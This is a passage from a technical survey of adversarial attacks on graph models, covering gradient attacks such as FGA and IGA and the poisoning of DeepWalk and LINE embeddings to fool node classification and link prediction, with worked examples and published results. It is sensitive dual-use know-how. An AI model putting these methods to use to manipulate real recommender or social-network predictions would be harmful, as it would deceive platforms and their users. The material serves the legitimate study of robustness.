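The Fast Gradient Attack, or FGA, takes the shortcut that Nettack avoids. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, start from the loss of the target node t, which is −ln p(y), and differentiate it with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix:

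g_ij = ∂L_t / ∂A_ij

A positive value means that adding an edge between i and j should raise the loss, and a negative value means that deleting one should. FGA averages g_ij and g_ji, takes the pair of nodes with the largest absolute value, and adds or deletes the edge between them. If the edge to add already exists, or the edge to delete doesn't, FGA moves on to the next pair. After each change, it recalculates all the gradients and repeats, for up to 20 changes.

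On Cora, the direct version of FGA fooled the GCN on every target and needed 3.2 changes on average. Nettack succeeded on 93% of targets and needed 6.1. But FGA used the gradients of the actual GCN and didn't have to preserve the degree distribution, so these results don't show that gradients are a better guide than exact scores, even though they seem to contradict Zügner and colleagues' result.

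FGA targets the label of one node. It can look like an attack on link prediction because it ranks pairs of nodes, but it ranks them only to choose which edges to change. Chen and colleagues argue that damaging an embedding also harms any task that later uses it. They tested this on node classification and community detection, but not on link prediction.

### The two objectives side by side

*Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, which shares several authors with the FGA paper, made the pair the target. The table compares its objective with Nettack's. The pair loss omits a constant weight, which does not change the best attack on a single pair.

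| | Attack on a node | Attack on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Target | node t with correct class y | pair (u, v), where Y is 1 if they are truly linked and 0 if not |
| Model's prediction | the class with the highest p(c) | a link if s_uv = sigmoid(z_u · z_v) is above 0.5 |
| Attacker maximises | max_{c ≠ y} ln p(c) − ln p(y) | −Y ln s_uv − (1 − Y) ln(1 − s_uv) |
| Limit | at most Δ changes | at most Δ changes, none of them to A_uv |

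The score of a pair depends on two embeddings, so a small change to the graph can affect it in two ways:

d(z_u · z_v) = dz_u · z_v + z_u · dz_v

The two terms can reinforce each other or cancel out. In the earlier example of four friends in a line, deleting the friendship between Ben and Cleo moved Ana's embedding from 1.65 to 2 and Cleo's from 0.425 to −0.5. If only Ana's embedding had moved, the product would have risen from 0.70 to 0.85, making the link look more likely. If only Cleo's had moved, the product would have fallen to −0.82. With both changes, it fell to −1. An attacker who considered only Ana's embedding could not have told whether the deletion would hide the link or expose it.

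The last row of the table bars the attacker from flipping the target pair itself, a restriction that node attacks don't need. An edge flip can't change a paper's subject, because the subject isn't part of the citation graph, but the correct answer for a pair is an entry of the adjacency matrix. If a fraudster who wants a site to recommend him to a stranger could add a friendship between them, the site would have nothing left to predict. The formal definition by Chen and colleagues allows the attacker to add any absent edge, which taken literally includes this one. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, explicitly forbid flipping the target pairs. Excluding the entry takes only one extra line of code.

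A pair also has only one wrong answer, so an attack must move its score in one particular direction. When papers are classified into seven subjects, Nettack can push a paper towards whichever of the other six is easiest to reach. Hiding a link and promoting one also differ in practice, since most pairs in any large network have no link. Bojchevski and Günnemann included three times as many absent links as real ones among their targets because attackers often care more about creating a recommendation than suppressing one. Even a score above 0.5 may not put a pair among the few suggestions that a recommender shows.

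### Which edges and how many pairs

In a two-layer model, a pair's score depends on the two-step neighbourhoods of both nodes, which gives the attacker more edges to choose from. On the Facebook graph of 4,039 people, a direct attack on one person can flip any of 4,038 possible edges. A direct attack on a pair can flip any of 8,074, excluding the edge between the two.

But the attacker may be able to reach only one end of the pair, as in Chen and colleagues' single-node attack. *IGA-LWP* (2026), an attack on models that predict link strength, includes a local version with the same restriction.

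An attacker can control one node of a pair but not the other, which has no close equivalent in node attacks. A node attacker either controls the target or has to work through other nodes. On Cora, Nettack left 1% of targets correctly classified in the first case and 67% in the second. A fraudster attacking the link prediction between his own account and a stranger's can change his own embedding directly. He can also change hers by befriending her friends, because her embedding depends on them.

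The number of possible target pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann could attack each of the 2,810 nodes in their version of Cora in turn, but that graph has about 3.9 million pairs. Researchers therefore test pair attacks on a sample, and the results depend on how they choose it.

Pairs also overlap, since every person belongs to thousands of them. Moving one person's embedding may change one label but up to 4,038 link scores. An attacker who hides one relationship can expose another by accident. This overlap also made hiding a set of pairs NP-hard, even for common neighbours.

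### When the link changes but the labels don't

An attack can succeed against a node but fail against a pair, or the reverse. Suppose a fixed classifier puts a node in one class if the first coordinate of its embedding is positive and in the other if it is negative. The link score is the sigmoid of the dot product, as before. The attack moves only v in the first case below and both nodes in the second.

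| | u | v | Dot product | Link score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | both positive |
| Case 1, after | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | both positive |
| Case 2, before | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | both positive |
| Case 2, after | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | both negative |

In the first case, the attack hides the link but changes neither label, because the classifier doesn't use the second coordinate. The attack would seem to have failed if it were measured by node classification. In the second case, both labels flip but the link score stays the same, so this would count as two successful node attacks and no successful pair attack.

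The first case can occur only if embeddings have at least two coordinates. If each embedding were a single number, as in the example with Ana and Cleo, the dot product would be positive exactly when both numbers had the same sign. The predicted link would then change only if exactly one of the labels did. Real embeddings often have dozens of coordinates or more, so there are many ways to change a dot product without moving an embedding across the boundary between two classes.

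The first case also shows that hiding one link can promote another. Suppose a third person, w, has the embedding (1, −2). When v moves from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the link score between v and w rises from 0.27 to 0.95.

The second case is less convincing if the classifier is retrained. Suppose the attack changes the sign of every embedding in the graph, not just those of u and v. All the dot products stay the same, and the old classifier gets every label wrong. A new classifier trained on the new embeddings would learn the reversed signs and get every label right again.

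This can even happen without an attack. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) points out that DeepWalk's training objective depends only on dot products, so all the embeddings can rotate together from one training run to the next. A classifier trained on the old embeddings then gives essentially random answers, while link prediction by dot product is unaffected. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) likewise distinguishes the stability of embeddings across runs from the stability of predictions made with them.

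If only u and v change sign, a retrained classifier still gets them wrong, because it learns from the other nodes that a positive coordinate means the positive class. But u and v have moved relative to the other nodes. A neighbour at (1, 0) had a link score of 0.73 with each of them and now has 0.27. A node attack of this kind therefore has to change some link scores to work after retraining, though not necessarily the score of any particular pair. Nettack's success against DeepWalk shows that node attacks can work after retraining in practice, because Zügner and colleagues trained both the embeddings and the classifier on the altered graph.

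### How much carries over from node attacks

These differences can reasonably be treated as details, because both kinds of attacker maximise a loss by changing a limited number of edges. The general formula by Sun and colleagues covers both, since its target can be a node, a link or a whole graph. A link is then a target with two possible labels, 1 and 0.

Nettack's margin carries over exactly. If "linked" and "not linked" are the two classes and the attacker wants to hide a link, the margin is

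ln(1 − s_uv) − ln s_uv = −(z_u · z_v)

so maximising it means making the dot product as low as possible. To promote a link, the attacker makes it as high as possible.

Most of Nettack's fast calculation would also work for pairs. Without ReLU, the embeddings of u and v are two rows of Ã²XW, so the attacker has to update two rows of Ã² after each flip instead of one. Changes to features are a little harder to handle. In the surrogate for a node, each feature contributes separately to the score of a class, but for a pair, changing the features of a shared neighbour moves both embeddings at once, which adds an extra term to their product.

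Bojchevski and Günnemann use much of the same method to attack a node and to attack pairs. For both, they estimate how an edge flip changes the embeddings, which requires the eigenvectors of a matrix and not just its eigenvalues. They then use the estimate to calculate a classification margin if the target is a node, or average precision if the targets are pairs. For a node, they consider flipping only edges that touch it, while for pairs they consider edges elsewhere in the graph.

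In *GraphAttacker*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built one system for attacking nodes, links and whole graphs. One network generates altered graphs, a second checks whether they resemble the original, and a third stands in for the model under attack. To switch from nodes to links, the user replaces only the third network. But they say earlier attacks are difficult to apply directly to a different task, because their designers tailored the search to one task.

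Researchers have also reused methods for attacking node classifiers, with a new loss, to attack link prediction. In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied one that others had developed, which differentiates through the training process, to a version of the graph autoencoder. They still define attacks on nodes and attacks on links as separate categories.

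In *Line Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2020) turn link prediction into node classification by using a line graph. Every edge of the original graph becomes a node in the line graph, and two of these nodes are connected if the original edges share an endpoint. To predict whether Ana and Cleo are friends, the model adds a node for that pair and classifies it.

This conversion works well for prediction but is awkward for attacks. If Ben and Cleo end their friendship, the line graph loses a node and all its edges, so one change in the original graph becomes several in the line graph. An attack such as Nettack, which flips edges one at a time, could also produce a line graph that doesn't correspond to any possible set of friendships. Preventing this would require constraints that bring back the original pair problem. Other predictors label each node by its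 distance from both members of the pair, so the same node has different inputs for different target pairs.

Sharing a formula also doesn't guarantee that the same edge changes will work. In a test on a Facebook graph, *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) found that Nettack was the most effective attack against a GCN. Against an older family of methods, which classify nodes by spreading information along edges, Nettack's changes produced a false-negative rate of at most 0.33, while an attack designed for that family exceeded 0.90. The task was the same, and only the type of model differed. Reusing Nettack's changes against a link predictor changes the objective too, and neither the Nettack paper nor the FGA paper measured how often changes chosen to flip a node's label also flip a particular link.

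## Poisoning random-walk embeddings (2018 to 2019)

Any attack that changes the graph used by DeepWalk, node2vec or LINE is a poisoning attack, so the attacker has to predict what the model will learn the next time its owner trains it. Nettack could keep its surrogate's weights fixed while it searched for changes, but DeepWalk learns only the node vectors, so it has no separate weights to fix.

Random walks add a second difficulty for attacks that use gradients. A sampled walk either crosses an edge or doesn't, so slightly reducing the weight of the friendship between Ben and Cleo usually leaves every walk unchanged but occasionally sends one down a different path. An attacker therefore can't differentiate through the sampling in the usual way.

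*Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoided both problems by replacing the walks with a matrix that could be calculated directly from the graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann did the same a year later.

### DeepWalk as a matrix

The matrix comes from Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*. DeepWalk trains two vectors per node, an embedding X_i and a context vector Y_i, on pairs of nodes that appear within T steps of each other in a walk. With negative sampling, training pushes the dot product X_i · Y_j towards the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how often i and j appear together with how often they would by chance. Qiu and colleagues proved that as the walks get longer, these ratios, divided by the number b of negative samples, approach the entries of

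M = vol(G) / (T b) × (P + P² + … + P^T) D⁻¹

D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. Each entry of P = D⁻¹A is the probability of moving from one node to another in one step, and each entry of P^r is the probability of doing so in exactly r steps. DeepWalk approximately factorises log M, where the logarithm is taken entry by entry.

For the four friends in a line, take T = 2 and b = 1. The degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so vol(G) is 6. A walk from Ana can't reach Cleo in one step, but reaches her in two with probability 1/2. The entry for Ana and Cleo is therefore (6/2) × (1/2) / 2 = 0.75, so they appear together three quarters as often as chance would suggest. If a newcomer, Eve, befriends Ana, half of the walks from Ana go to Eve instead of Ben, and the entry falls to 0.5. An attacker can therefore lower a DeepWalk entry by adding edges. Adding edges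 can't lower the common-neighbours score, which is still 1 because Ana and Cleo still have Ben as a common friend.

LINE's second set of vectors is the special case T = 1. The matrix entry for nodes i and j is vol(G) A_ij / (b d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of edges node i has (its degree), so the entry depends only on whether the two nodes share an edge and on their degrees. Node2vec also has a matrix, but computing it takes a lot of computation because each step of the walk depends on the previous two nodes.

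The proof assumes infinitely long walks and enough dimensions for every dot product to take any value. It also assumes that the graph is undirected, connected and not bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. The line of four friends and a graph of users and products are both bipartite, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, although the formula still gives an answer.

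In practice, walks are finite and embeddings often have 64 or 128 dimensions. Qiu and colleagues factorised the matrix explicitly and obtained embeddings that classified nodes better than DeepWalk's or LINE's, by up to 50% in relative terms. The matrix is therefore only an approximate surrogate for the trained model, and an attacker has to retrain DeepWalk to find out whether an attack has worked.

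### Damaging the whole embedding

Bojchevski and Günnemann write the attack as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

maximise L(Â, Z\*) over altered graphs Â, where Z\* is the embedding Z that minimises L(Â, Z)

The inner problem is ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker picks f edge flips that leave even the best embedding with a high loss.

The matrix removes the inner problem. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple layers, each with a weight called a singular value. The best approximation with K dimensions keeps the K layers with the largest singular values, so its error depends only on the rest:

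L = √(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + … + σ²_N)

Suppose the singular values are 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the embedding has two dimensions. The loss is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. If an attack changes the values to 4, 4, 3 and 2, the loss rises to 3.61, because more of the graph's structure lies outside the two dimensions. The attacker can calculate the loss without sampling a walk or training an embedding.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still be slow. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead start from the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that solve

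A u = λ D u

An eigenvector assigns a number to every node, such that the average of a node's neighbours equals λ times its own number. When λ is close to 1, neighbours mostly have similar numbers, and a change of sign often marks the boundary between two loosely connected parts of the graph. Flipping the edge between i and j changes the eigenvalue by approximately

Δλ = Δw (2 u_i u_j − λ (u_i² + u_j²))

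where Δw is +1 if the attacker adds the edge and −1 if they delete it, and the eigenvector is scaled so that Σ d_i u_i² = 1. The first term comes from the new entry in the adjacency matrix, and the second from the change in the two nodes' degrees.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and an edge is added between nodes with u_i = 0.3 and u_j = 0.2, which are on the same side of the boundary. The two terms are 0.12 and 0.117, so they nearly cancel and the eigenvalue rises by only 0.003. If u_j = −0.2, the edge joins opposite sides and the eigenvalue falls by 0.237. Deleting either edge would have the opposite effect.

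Each eigenvalue enters the matrix as the sum λ + λ² + … + λ^T, which magnifies the difference. With T = 5, the setting in the experiments, the edge between opposite sides lowers this sum from 3.69 to 1.72. One eigenvalue isn't enough to determine whether a flip helps the attacker, because the loss includes only the values outside the top K. The attack therefore updates all the eigenvalues and divides the absolute value of each sum by the smallest degree in the graph to get an upper bound on a singular value. It then sorts the bounds and calculates the loss from those beyond the first K.

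This calculation leaves out the logarithm, because there was no known way to derive the singular values of log M from those of M. *Network community detection via neural embeddings* still described the logarithm as an obstacle in 2023, and its analysis of DeepWalk relied on an approximation for large T.

The eigenvalue formula is rough on a tiny graph. In the line of four friends, the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.5. If Ben and Cleo end their friendship, the formula predicts a rise to 0.75, but the true value is 1 because the graph splits in two. On Cora, where one edge is a tiny part of the graph, the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. Over 20,000 random flips, the estimated loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, including the logarithm. The correlation was only 0.11 for a gradient-based version of the attack.

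The attack can delete any edge except one per node, which it sets aside at random so that no node becomes isolated. For additions, it considers a random sample of 20,000 absent edges because it can't consider them all. It scores each flip separately and makes the f best ones, which takes a few seconds. For additions, it worked better to first add several times as many random edges as needed and then delete the surplus.

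Bojchevski and Günnemann measured the damage by node classification. On PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered performance by more than 23%. On Cora, the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the best simple rule. The chosen edges did not stand out by degree or centrality, so a simple filter would probably miss them. The attack also worked on the original skip-gram version of DeepWalk. Deleting 500 edges from Cora lowered that version's classification score by 4.7%, compared with 5.2% for the matrix version.

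### The same deletions, measured on labels and links

Gupta and Chakraborty (2021) reran the general attack in *VIKING* and measured both node classification and link prediction. The table shows their results on Cora after 1,000 deletions. The label score is F1 and the link score is average precision. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Embedding | Labels: original graph | Labels: random deletion | Labels: general attack | Links: original graph | Links: random deletion | Links: general attack |
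|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk (matrix) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepWalk (skip-gram) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| node2vec | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LINE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The attack did more damage to node classification than random deletion did, by 0.05 to 0.09. It did no more damage than random deletion to link prediction, and slightly less for two of the four embeddings. This is direct evidence that an attack that chooses edges without regard to node pairs can work well against node classification but poorly against link prediction.

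Gupta and Chakraborty also proposed their own attack, which uses the nodes' labels to choose edges. It too barely beat random deletion on Cora's links, with scores only 0.01 lower for each embedding. On Citeseer, a smaller citation graph, the same number of deletions lowered skip-gram DeepWalk's average precision from 0.95 to 0.81, so label-based attacks can still considerably harm link prediction. On one type of artificial graph, however, every attack they tried improved skip-gram DeepWalk's link predictions, by 1 to 13%. They suggest that the deletions may have left a sparser graph whose remaining structure was easier to recognise.

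### Why a target pair needs eigenvectors

Eigenvalues describe the shape of a graph but not which person holds which position in it. If Ana and Ben swapped places in the line of friends, Ana and Cleo would go from sharing a friend to being friends, but every eigenvalue would stay the same, and so would any loss computed only from eigenvalues. To attack particular pairs, Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore also estimate how a flip changes the eigenvectors.

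They use a simplified embedding in which node s has the coordinate g_y u_y(s) in dimension y. Here u_y(s) is the node's number in eigenvector y, and g_y is the sum λ_y + … + λ_y^T. The score of a pair (s, t) is then

z_s · z_t = Σ_y g_y² u_y(s) u_y(t)

If the entries for s and t in some eigenvector are 0.3 and 0.2, that dimension raises their score. If a flip changes t's entry to −0.2, that dimension lowers their score by the same amount, even if the eigenvalue doesn't change.

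The change in an eigenvector is approximately

Δu = −(A − λD)⁺ (ΔA − Δλ D − λ ΔD) u

ΔA and ΔD are the changes to the adjacency and degree matrices. The symbol ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The pseudo-inverse is the slowest part to compute, but it doesn't depend on which edge the attacker flips, so it can be computed once per dimension and reused for all candidates. The whole step took a few minutes on the graphs in these experiments. Its running time grows faster than the square of the number of nodes, which would make it impractical on a network the size of VK's.

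Both the general attack and the attack on pairs avoid comparing a node's old vector with its new one. That comparison would be misleading because embeddings rotate noticeably between training runs. *Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection* (2026), which uses embeddings to find when a network changed, reduced the average error from 2.44 to 1.12 by first aligning the separately trained embeddings.

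For the attack on pairs, Bojchevski and Günnemann first remove the target links from the graph and compute an embedding. For each candidate flip, they estimate the new embedding, score all the target pairs, and calculate the average precision. They make the f flips with the lowest estimated precision, then train ordinary DeepWalk on the altered graph and measure the actual performance.

Average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the targets are one true link and three absent ones, and the true link ranks first. A flip that moves it to second place lowers the average precision from 1 to 0.5. A flip that lowers all four scores equally leaves the average precision unchanged, even though it makes the true link look less likely. The objective is also useless for a single target pair, because the average precision of one true link on its own is always 1. An attacker who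 wanted to hide a single friendship could use the same estimated embedding but would have to minimise the dot product instead.

On Cora, the attack lowered link prediction performance by almost 10% by flipping about 12.5% of the edges, or roughly 1,000 out of 8,000. It did significantly better than random flips and the other simple rules, unlike the general attack in Gupta and Chakraborty's test. The fall was fairly modest, given that the attacker had to know the whole graph and change so many edges.

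### A gradient through finished training

Sun and colleagues also start from the matrix but still use the gradient. In their terms, an integrity attack hides or promotes one target pair, and an availability attack lowers the average precision over a set of test pairs. Both terms and the method of computing the gradient come from *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which describes an attack on recommender systems.

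The quantity that the attacker minimises is

- to hide a pair: X_i · X_j
- to promote a pair: −X_i · X_j
- for an availability attack: the sum of X_i · X_j over true test links, minus the same sum over absent ones

Optimising each goal requires its gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix A. The chain rule splits this gradient into the derivatives of the goal with respect to the embedding X, of X with respect to the factorised matrix Z, and of Z with respect to A. The first is easy to compute because the goals are sums of dot products. The retraining problem arises in the second.

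For this part, Sun and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. Here they say only that, once training has finished, no small change to a node's vector can improve the fit:

Σ_j (Z_ij − X_i · Y_j) Y_j = 0

This equation must also hold after the attacker changes Z, so X_i has to move just enough to restore it. With the context vectors Y held fixed, that movement is

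∂X_i / ∂Z_ij = (Σ_k Y_k Y_kᵀ)⁻¹ Y_j

Suppose the embedding has one dimension and a node has two entries in Z, 1 and 3, with context vectors 1 and 2. The best fit is X = (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 1.4. According to the formula, raising the second entry by 0.1 should raise X by 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. Retraining with the same context vectors also gives 1.44, so the attacker can use the formula instead of retraining.

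The third part is the derivative of the matrix. A walk of r steps can use an altered edge at any step, so the derivative of P^r is a sum of r terms, one for each step. For LINE, the derivative of Z_ij is 1 / A_ij. An absent edge has A_ij = 0, which would give no usable gradient, so Sun and colleagues start absent edges at a small value such as 0.001.

They also treat the degrees and vol(G) as constants, which makes the derivative simpler but less accurate. Holding the degrees constant in Bojchevski and Günnemann's eigenvalue formula would remove the second term and change the predicted effect of the edge within one side from 0.003 to 0.12.

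The gradient requires edges with fractional weights, but an edge in the actual graph is either present or absent. The attack therefore first adjusts all the weights in small steps, clipping them to stay between 0 and 1, and then converts the result back to whole edges, a step called projection. An attacker who can only add edges picks the absent ones whose weights ended up closest to 1, and an attacker who can only delete picks the existing ones with weights closest to 0. Sun and colleagues project only once, at the end. Projecting every few steps would be more accurate but could take longer to converge.

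### Results on DeepWalk and LINE

For the availability attack, Sun and colleagues tested equal numbers of true and absent links and didn't let the attacker flip any of them. The table gives the average precision on Cora.

| Change to the graph | DeepWalk | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| 25 edges added by the attack | 0.832 | 0.898 |
| 100 edges added by the attack | 0.666 | 0.886 |
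| 300 edges added by the attack | 0.503 | 0.766 |
| 300 random edges added | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| 300 edges deleted by the attack | 0.835 | 0.861 |
| 300 random edges deleted | 0.913 | 0.886 |

Because half of the test pairs are true links, random guessing scores about 0.5. The 300 additions therefore made DeepWalk no better than guessing on these pairs, while 300 random additions had no visible effect. On Citeseer, 300 additions reduced DeepWalk's score from 0.940 to 0.433, so it tended to rank absent links above true ones.

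These results cover only the pairs the attacker targeted, so they don't show that DeepWalk became useless for the rest of the graph. The share of edges changed on Cora is unclear because the paper's edge count of 2,708 is the same as its node count and looks like a misprint.

LINE was harder to attack. With 100 or fewer deletions, the attack on LINE did less damage than random deletion. One possible reason is that an edge affects fewer entries in LINE's matrix than in DeepWalk's. In DeepWalk's matrix, an edge changes the entry for any pair of nodes connected by a short walk through it. In LINE's matrix, an edge directly changes only its own entry and affects others only through the degrees of its two endpoints. The gradient for LINE treats degrees as constant, so it captures only the direct effect.

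Sun and colleagues tested transfer by training other models, including node2vec and spectral clustering, on the altered graphs. Changes chosen using DeepWalk transferred better than those chosen using LINE, and a graph autoencoder was the most resistant model. *IGA-LWP* reports transfer in the other direction, where edge changes chosen using a different model increased the errors of DeepWalk and node2vec in predicting link strength.

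### Which edges the attack chooses

In the integrity attacks, Sun and colleagues tested 32 target pairs for each setting. When a direct attack promotes the pair (i, j), it tends to connect i to the neighbours of j, and j to the neighbours of i. An indirect attack can't change the edges of either node, so it connects the neighbours of i to the neighbours of j. Both attacks create short walks between i and j.

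A much simpler method promoted links about as well as the gradient-based one. It ranks nodes by personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walker visits each node if it keeps returning to a chosen starting point. It then connects the targets to the highest-ranked nodes. The gradient may therefore offer little advantage to an attacker who controls a target's edges and only wants to promote one link.

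Hiding a link by adding edges can be even simpler. In the direct attack on DeepWalk for Cora, adding random edges lowered the similarity score by as much as 0.8, about the same as the optimised attack. The added edges draw walks away from the target pair, as Eve's friendship with Ana did. A person may therefore be able to hide a relationship from DeepWalk by making unrelated friends, although this had a negligible effect on the similarity indices in the large phone network.

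Sun and colleagues attacked a co-authorship network of 1,000 researchers, half in machine learning and data mining and half in computer security. They tried to lower the predicted score for a link between John Mitchell, a security researcher, and Trevor Hastie, who works in machine learning. The attack could only delete edges between other researchers. Five deletions reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.37.

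The first two deleted edges were on the shortest path between the targets. Several of the five deleted edges joined the two fields, although such edges made up only 3.6% of the network's edges. In an availability attack on the same network, 39 of the top 40 added edges joined the two fields, compared with about half of all possible additions. Sun and colleagues suggest that these edges disrupt the flow of information between communities. The eigenvalue formula makes this idea more precise, because in it an edge between nodes with opposite signs changes the eigenvalue far more than an edge within a community.

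### Whether adding or deleting does more harm

Bojchevski and Günnemann found that deleting edges harmed link prediction more than adding them, but Sun and colleagues found adding edges much more effective. Both attacked DeepWalk on Cora, so the type of network can't explain the difference.

The choice of candidates is a likely explanation, though neither paper tests it. On Cora, an attacker can choose from several thousand edges to delete but about 3.9 million to add. Sun and colleagues searched all the absent edges outside the test set. If Bojchevski and Günnemann used the same sample of 20,000 for link prediction as for their general attack, they considered only about 0.5% of the possible additions but nearly all the useful deletions. To add 1,000 edges, their attack would then have had to take the best 5% of a random sample, whereas a full search could take the best 0.03% of all absent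 edges.

The results for random changes support this explanation. In Sun and colleagues' test, 300 random additions and 300 random deletions both left DeepWalk's average precision close to its original level. The large gap appeared only when the attack chose its edges, which suggests that the best additions are rare enough that a small sample could easily miss them.

The objectives may also matter. Sun and colleagues subtract the total score of the absent links from that of the true ones, so raising the score of any absent link helps the attack, and adding edges is a natural way to do that. Bojchevski and Günnemann count a change only if it affects the ranking. They also estimate each flip separately, so their best flips may duplicate one another, while the gradient method adjusts all the weights together. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested three absent links for every true one instead of equal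 numbers, so the sizes of the two falls are hard to compare. None of these differences clearly favours deletion on its own.

The results are less dramatic for attacks that don't optimise their choices. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) compared nine embedding methods under attacks that follow simple rules, such as deleting the edges between the nodes with the most connections. When these attacks could change 20% of the edges, additions did more harm to node classification, but deletions did marginally more harm to network reconstruction, which tests how well a model can recover all the original links from the embeddings. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack also harmed node classification more through additions on PolBlogs. Whether adding or deleting edges works better therefore seems to depend on the task as well as on how the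 attack chooses edges.

Mara and colleagues also found that the attacks harmed node classification more than network reconstruction. They tested classification on sparse citation graphs and reconstruction on denser graphs of friends and blogs, so the graphs may explain part of the difference. After an attacker deletes 20% of the edges, a paper in Citeseer has fewer than three citations on average, while a person in the Facebook graph still has about 35 friends.

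## Gradient attacks on graph autoencoders (2018 to 2026)

Unlike with DeepWalk, an attacker can differentiate a graph autoencoder's predictions directly and hold the model's weights fixed while changing the graph. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used both properties in the iterative gradient attack (IGA). Later researchers adapted it to poisoning and to the task of predicting link strength.

### How the iterative gradient attack works

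The attacker starts by training an autoencoder on the original graph in the usual way, with a loss that sums over all pairs. They then freeze the weights and replace this loss with the loss on the target pair alone:

L_t = −w Y ln s_t − (1 − Y) ln(1 − s_t)

Here s_t is the target pair's score, Y is 1 for a true link and 0 otherwise, and w is the same constant as in training. The attack adjusts the graph to increase L_t, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

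IGA finds the edges that matter in almost the same way as the Fast Gradient Attack on node classifiers. It differentiates L_t with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix and averages the two values for each pair of nodes. The sign of the average indicates whether to add an edge (positive) or delete one (negative).

Suppose the three largest gradients by magnitude are +0.9 for an existing edge, −0.8 for another existing edge, and +0.5 for an absent edge. IGA skips the first edge because it already exists, and deletes the second. It then recalculates all the gradients on the altered graph, and if +0.5 is still the largest permitted value, it adds the third edge. IGA would also skip an absent edge with a negative gradient, since there is nothing to delete.

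In a complete example using the four friends in a line, the attacker wants to hide the link between Ana and Cleo, which has a score of 0.67. The table leaves out the constant w, which doesn't affect the ranking, and the target pair, which the attacker may not change.

| Pair | Edge | Averaged gradient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben–Cleo | present | −0.12 | delete |
| Cleo–Dan | present | +0.06 | skip |
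| Ana–Dan | absent | −0.04 | skip |
| Ben–Dan | absent | +0.03 | permitted, but smaller |
| Ana–Ben | present | +0.02 | skip |

IGA therefore deletes the friendship between Ben and Cleo, which flips the prediction. The gradient identifies the right edge but underestimates the effect of deleting it. Extrapolating the gradient to a full deletion predicts that the dot product of Ana's and Cleo's embeddings will fall from 0.70 to −0.03, but it falls to −1. This is why IGA recalculates the gradients after each change.

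The paper's text is a better guide to implementing the attack than its pseudocode. With one change per round, the pseudocode changes nothing if the largest value belongs to a forbidden flip, so the next round calculates the same gradients and the attack stalls. In the text's version, the attack moves on to the next permitted edge.

Since IGA shares its search method with the Fast Gradient Attack, the only part specific to pairs is its objective.

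### Results on three networks

Chen and colleagues tested IGA on a network of co-authors in network science, a network of interacting yeast proteins, and the Facebook graph. The budget for each target was its link degree. They compared IGA with three simpler attacks. The first calculates the gradient only once and uses it to choose all its changes. The second, DICE, was originally a method for hiding communities. Their version uses half of the budget to delete edges at the target nodes and half to connect those nodes to others. The third adds and deletes edges at random.

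The table shows the attack success rate against the autoencoder.

| | Co-authors | Yeast | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,461 | 2,375 | 4,039 |
| Average link degree | 10 | 59 | 190 |
| IGA, any edge | 56% | 70% | 53% |
| IGA, edges of one endpoint only | 24% | 32% | 23% |
| Gradient calculated once | 25% | 37% | 15% |
| DICE | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recalculating the gradient roughly doubled the success rate on the first two networks and more than tripled it on Facebook, where the budget was largest. This makes sense because a gradient calculated on the original graph becomes less accurate with every change to the graph.

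Restricting the attack to one endpoint cut its success rate by more than half. The restricted attack failed on about three quarters of the Facebook targets, even though the attacker knew all the model's weights.

### Whether a few changes are enough

On Facebook, IGA changed an average of 135 edges per target link, or about 0.15% of all friendships. Chen and colleagues describe the altered network as "almost the same as the original one", which is true of the whole graph. But the average link degree was only 190, so the number of changes equaled about 70% of the friendships of the two people involved.

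This average overstates how many changes a successful attack needs, because it counts each failed attack as having used its full budget. The random attack never succeeded against the autoencoder, so its average of 199 changes must be the average budget of the pairs tested. If the 47% of pairs on which IGA failed had typical budgets, the successful attacks changed about 78 edges on average. The same calculation gives about 36 changes out of an average budget of 71 for the yeast data, and 6 out of 11 for the co-author data.

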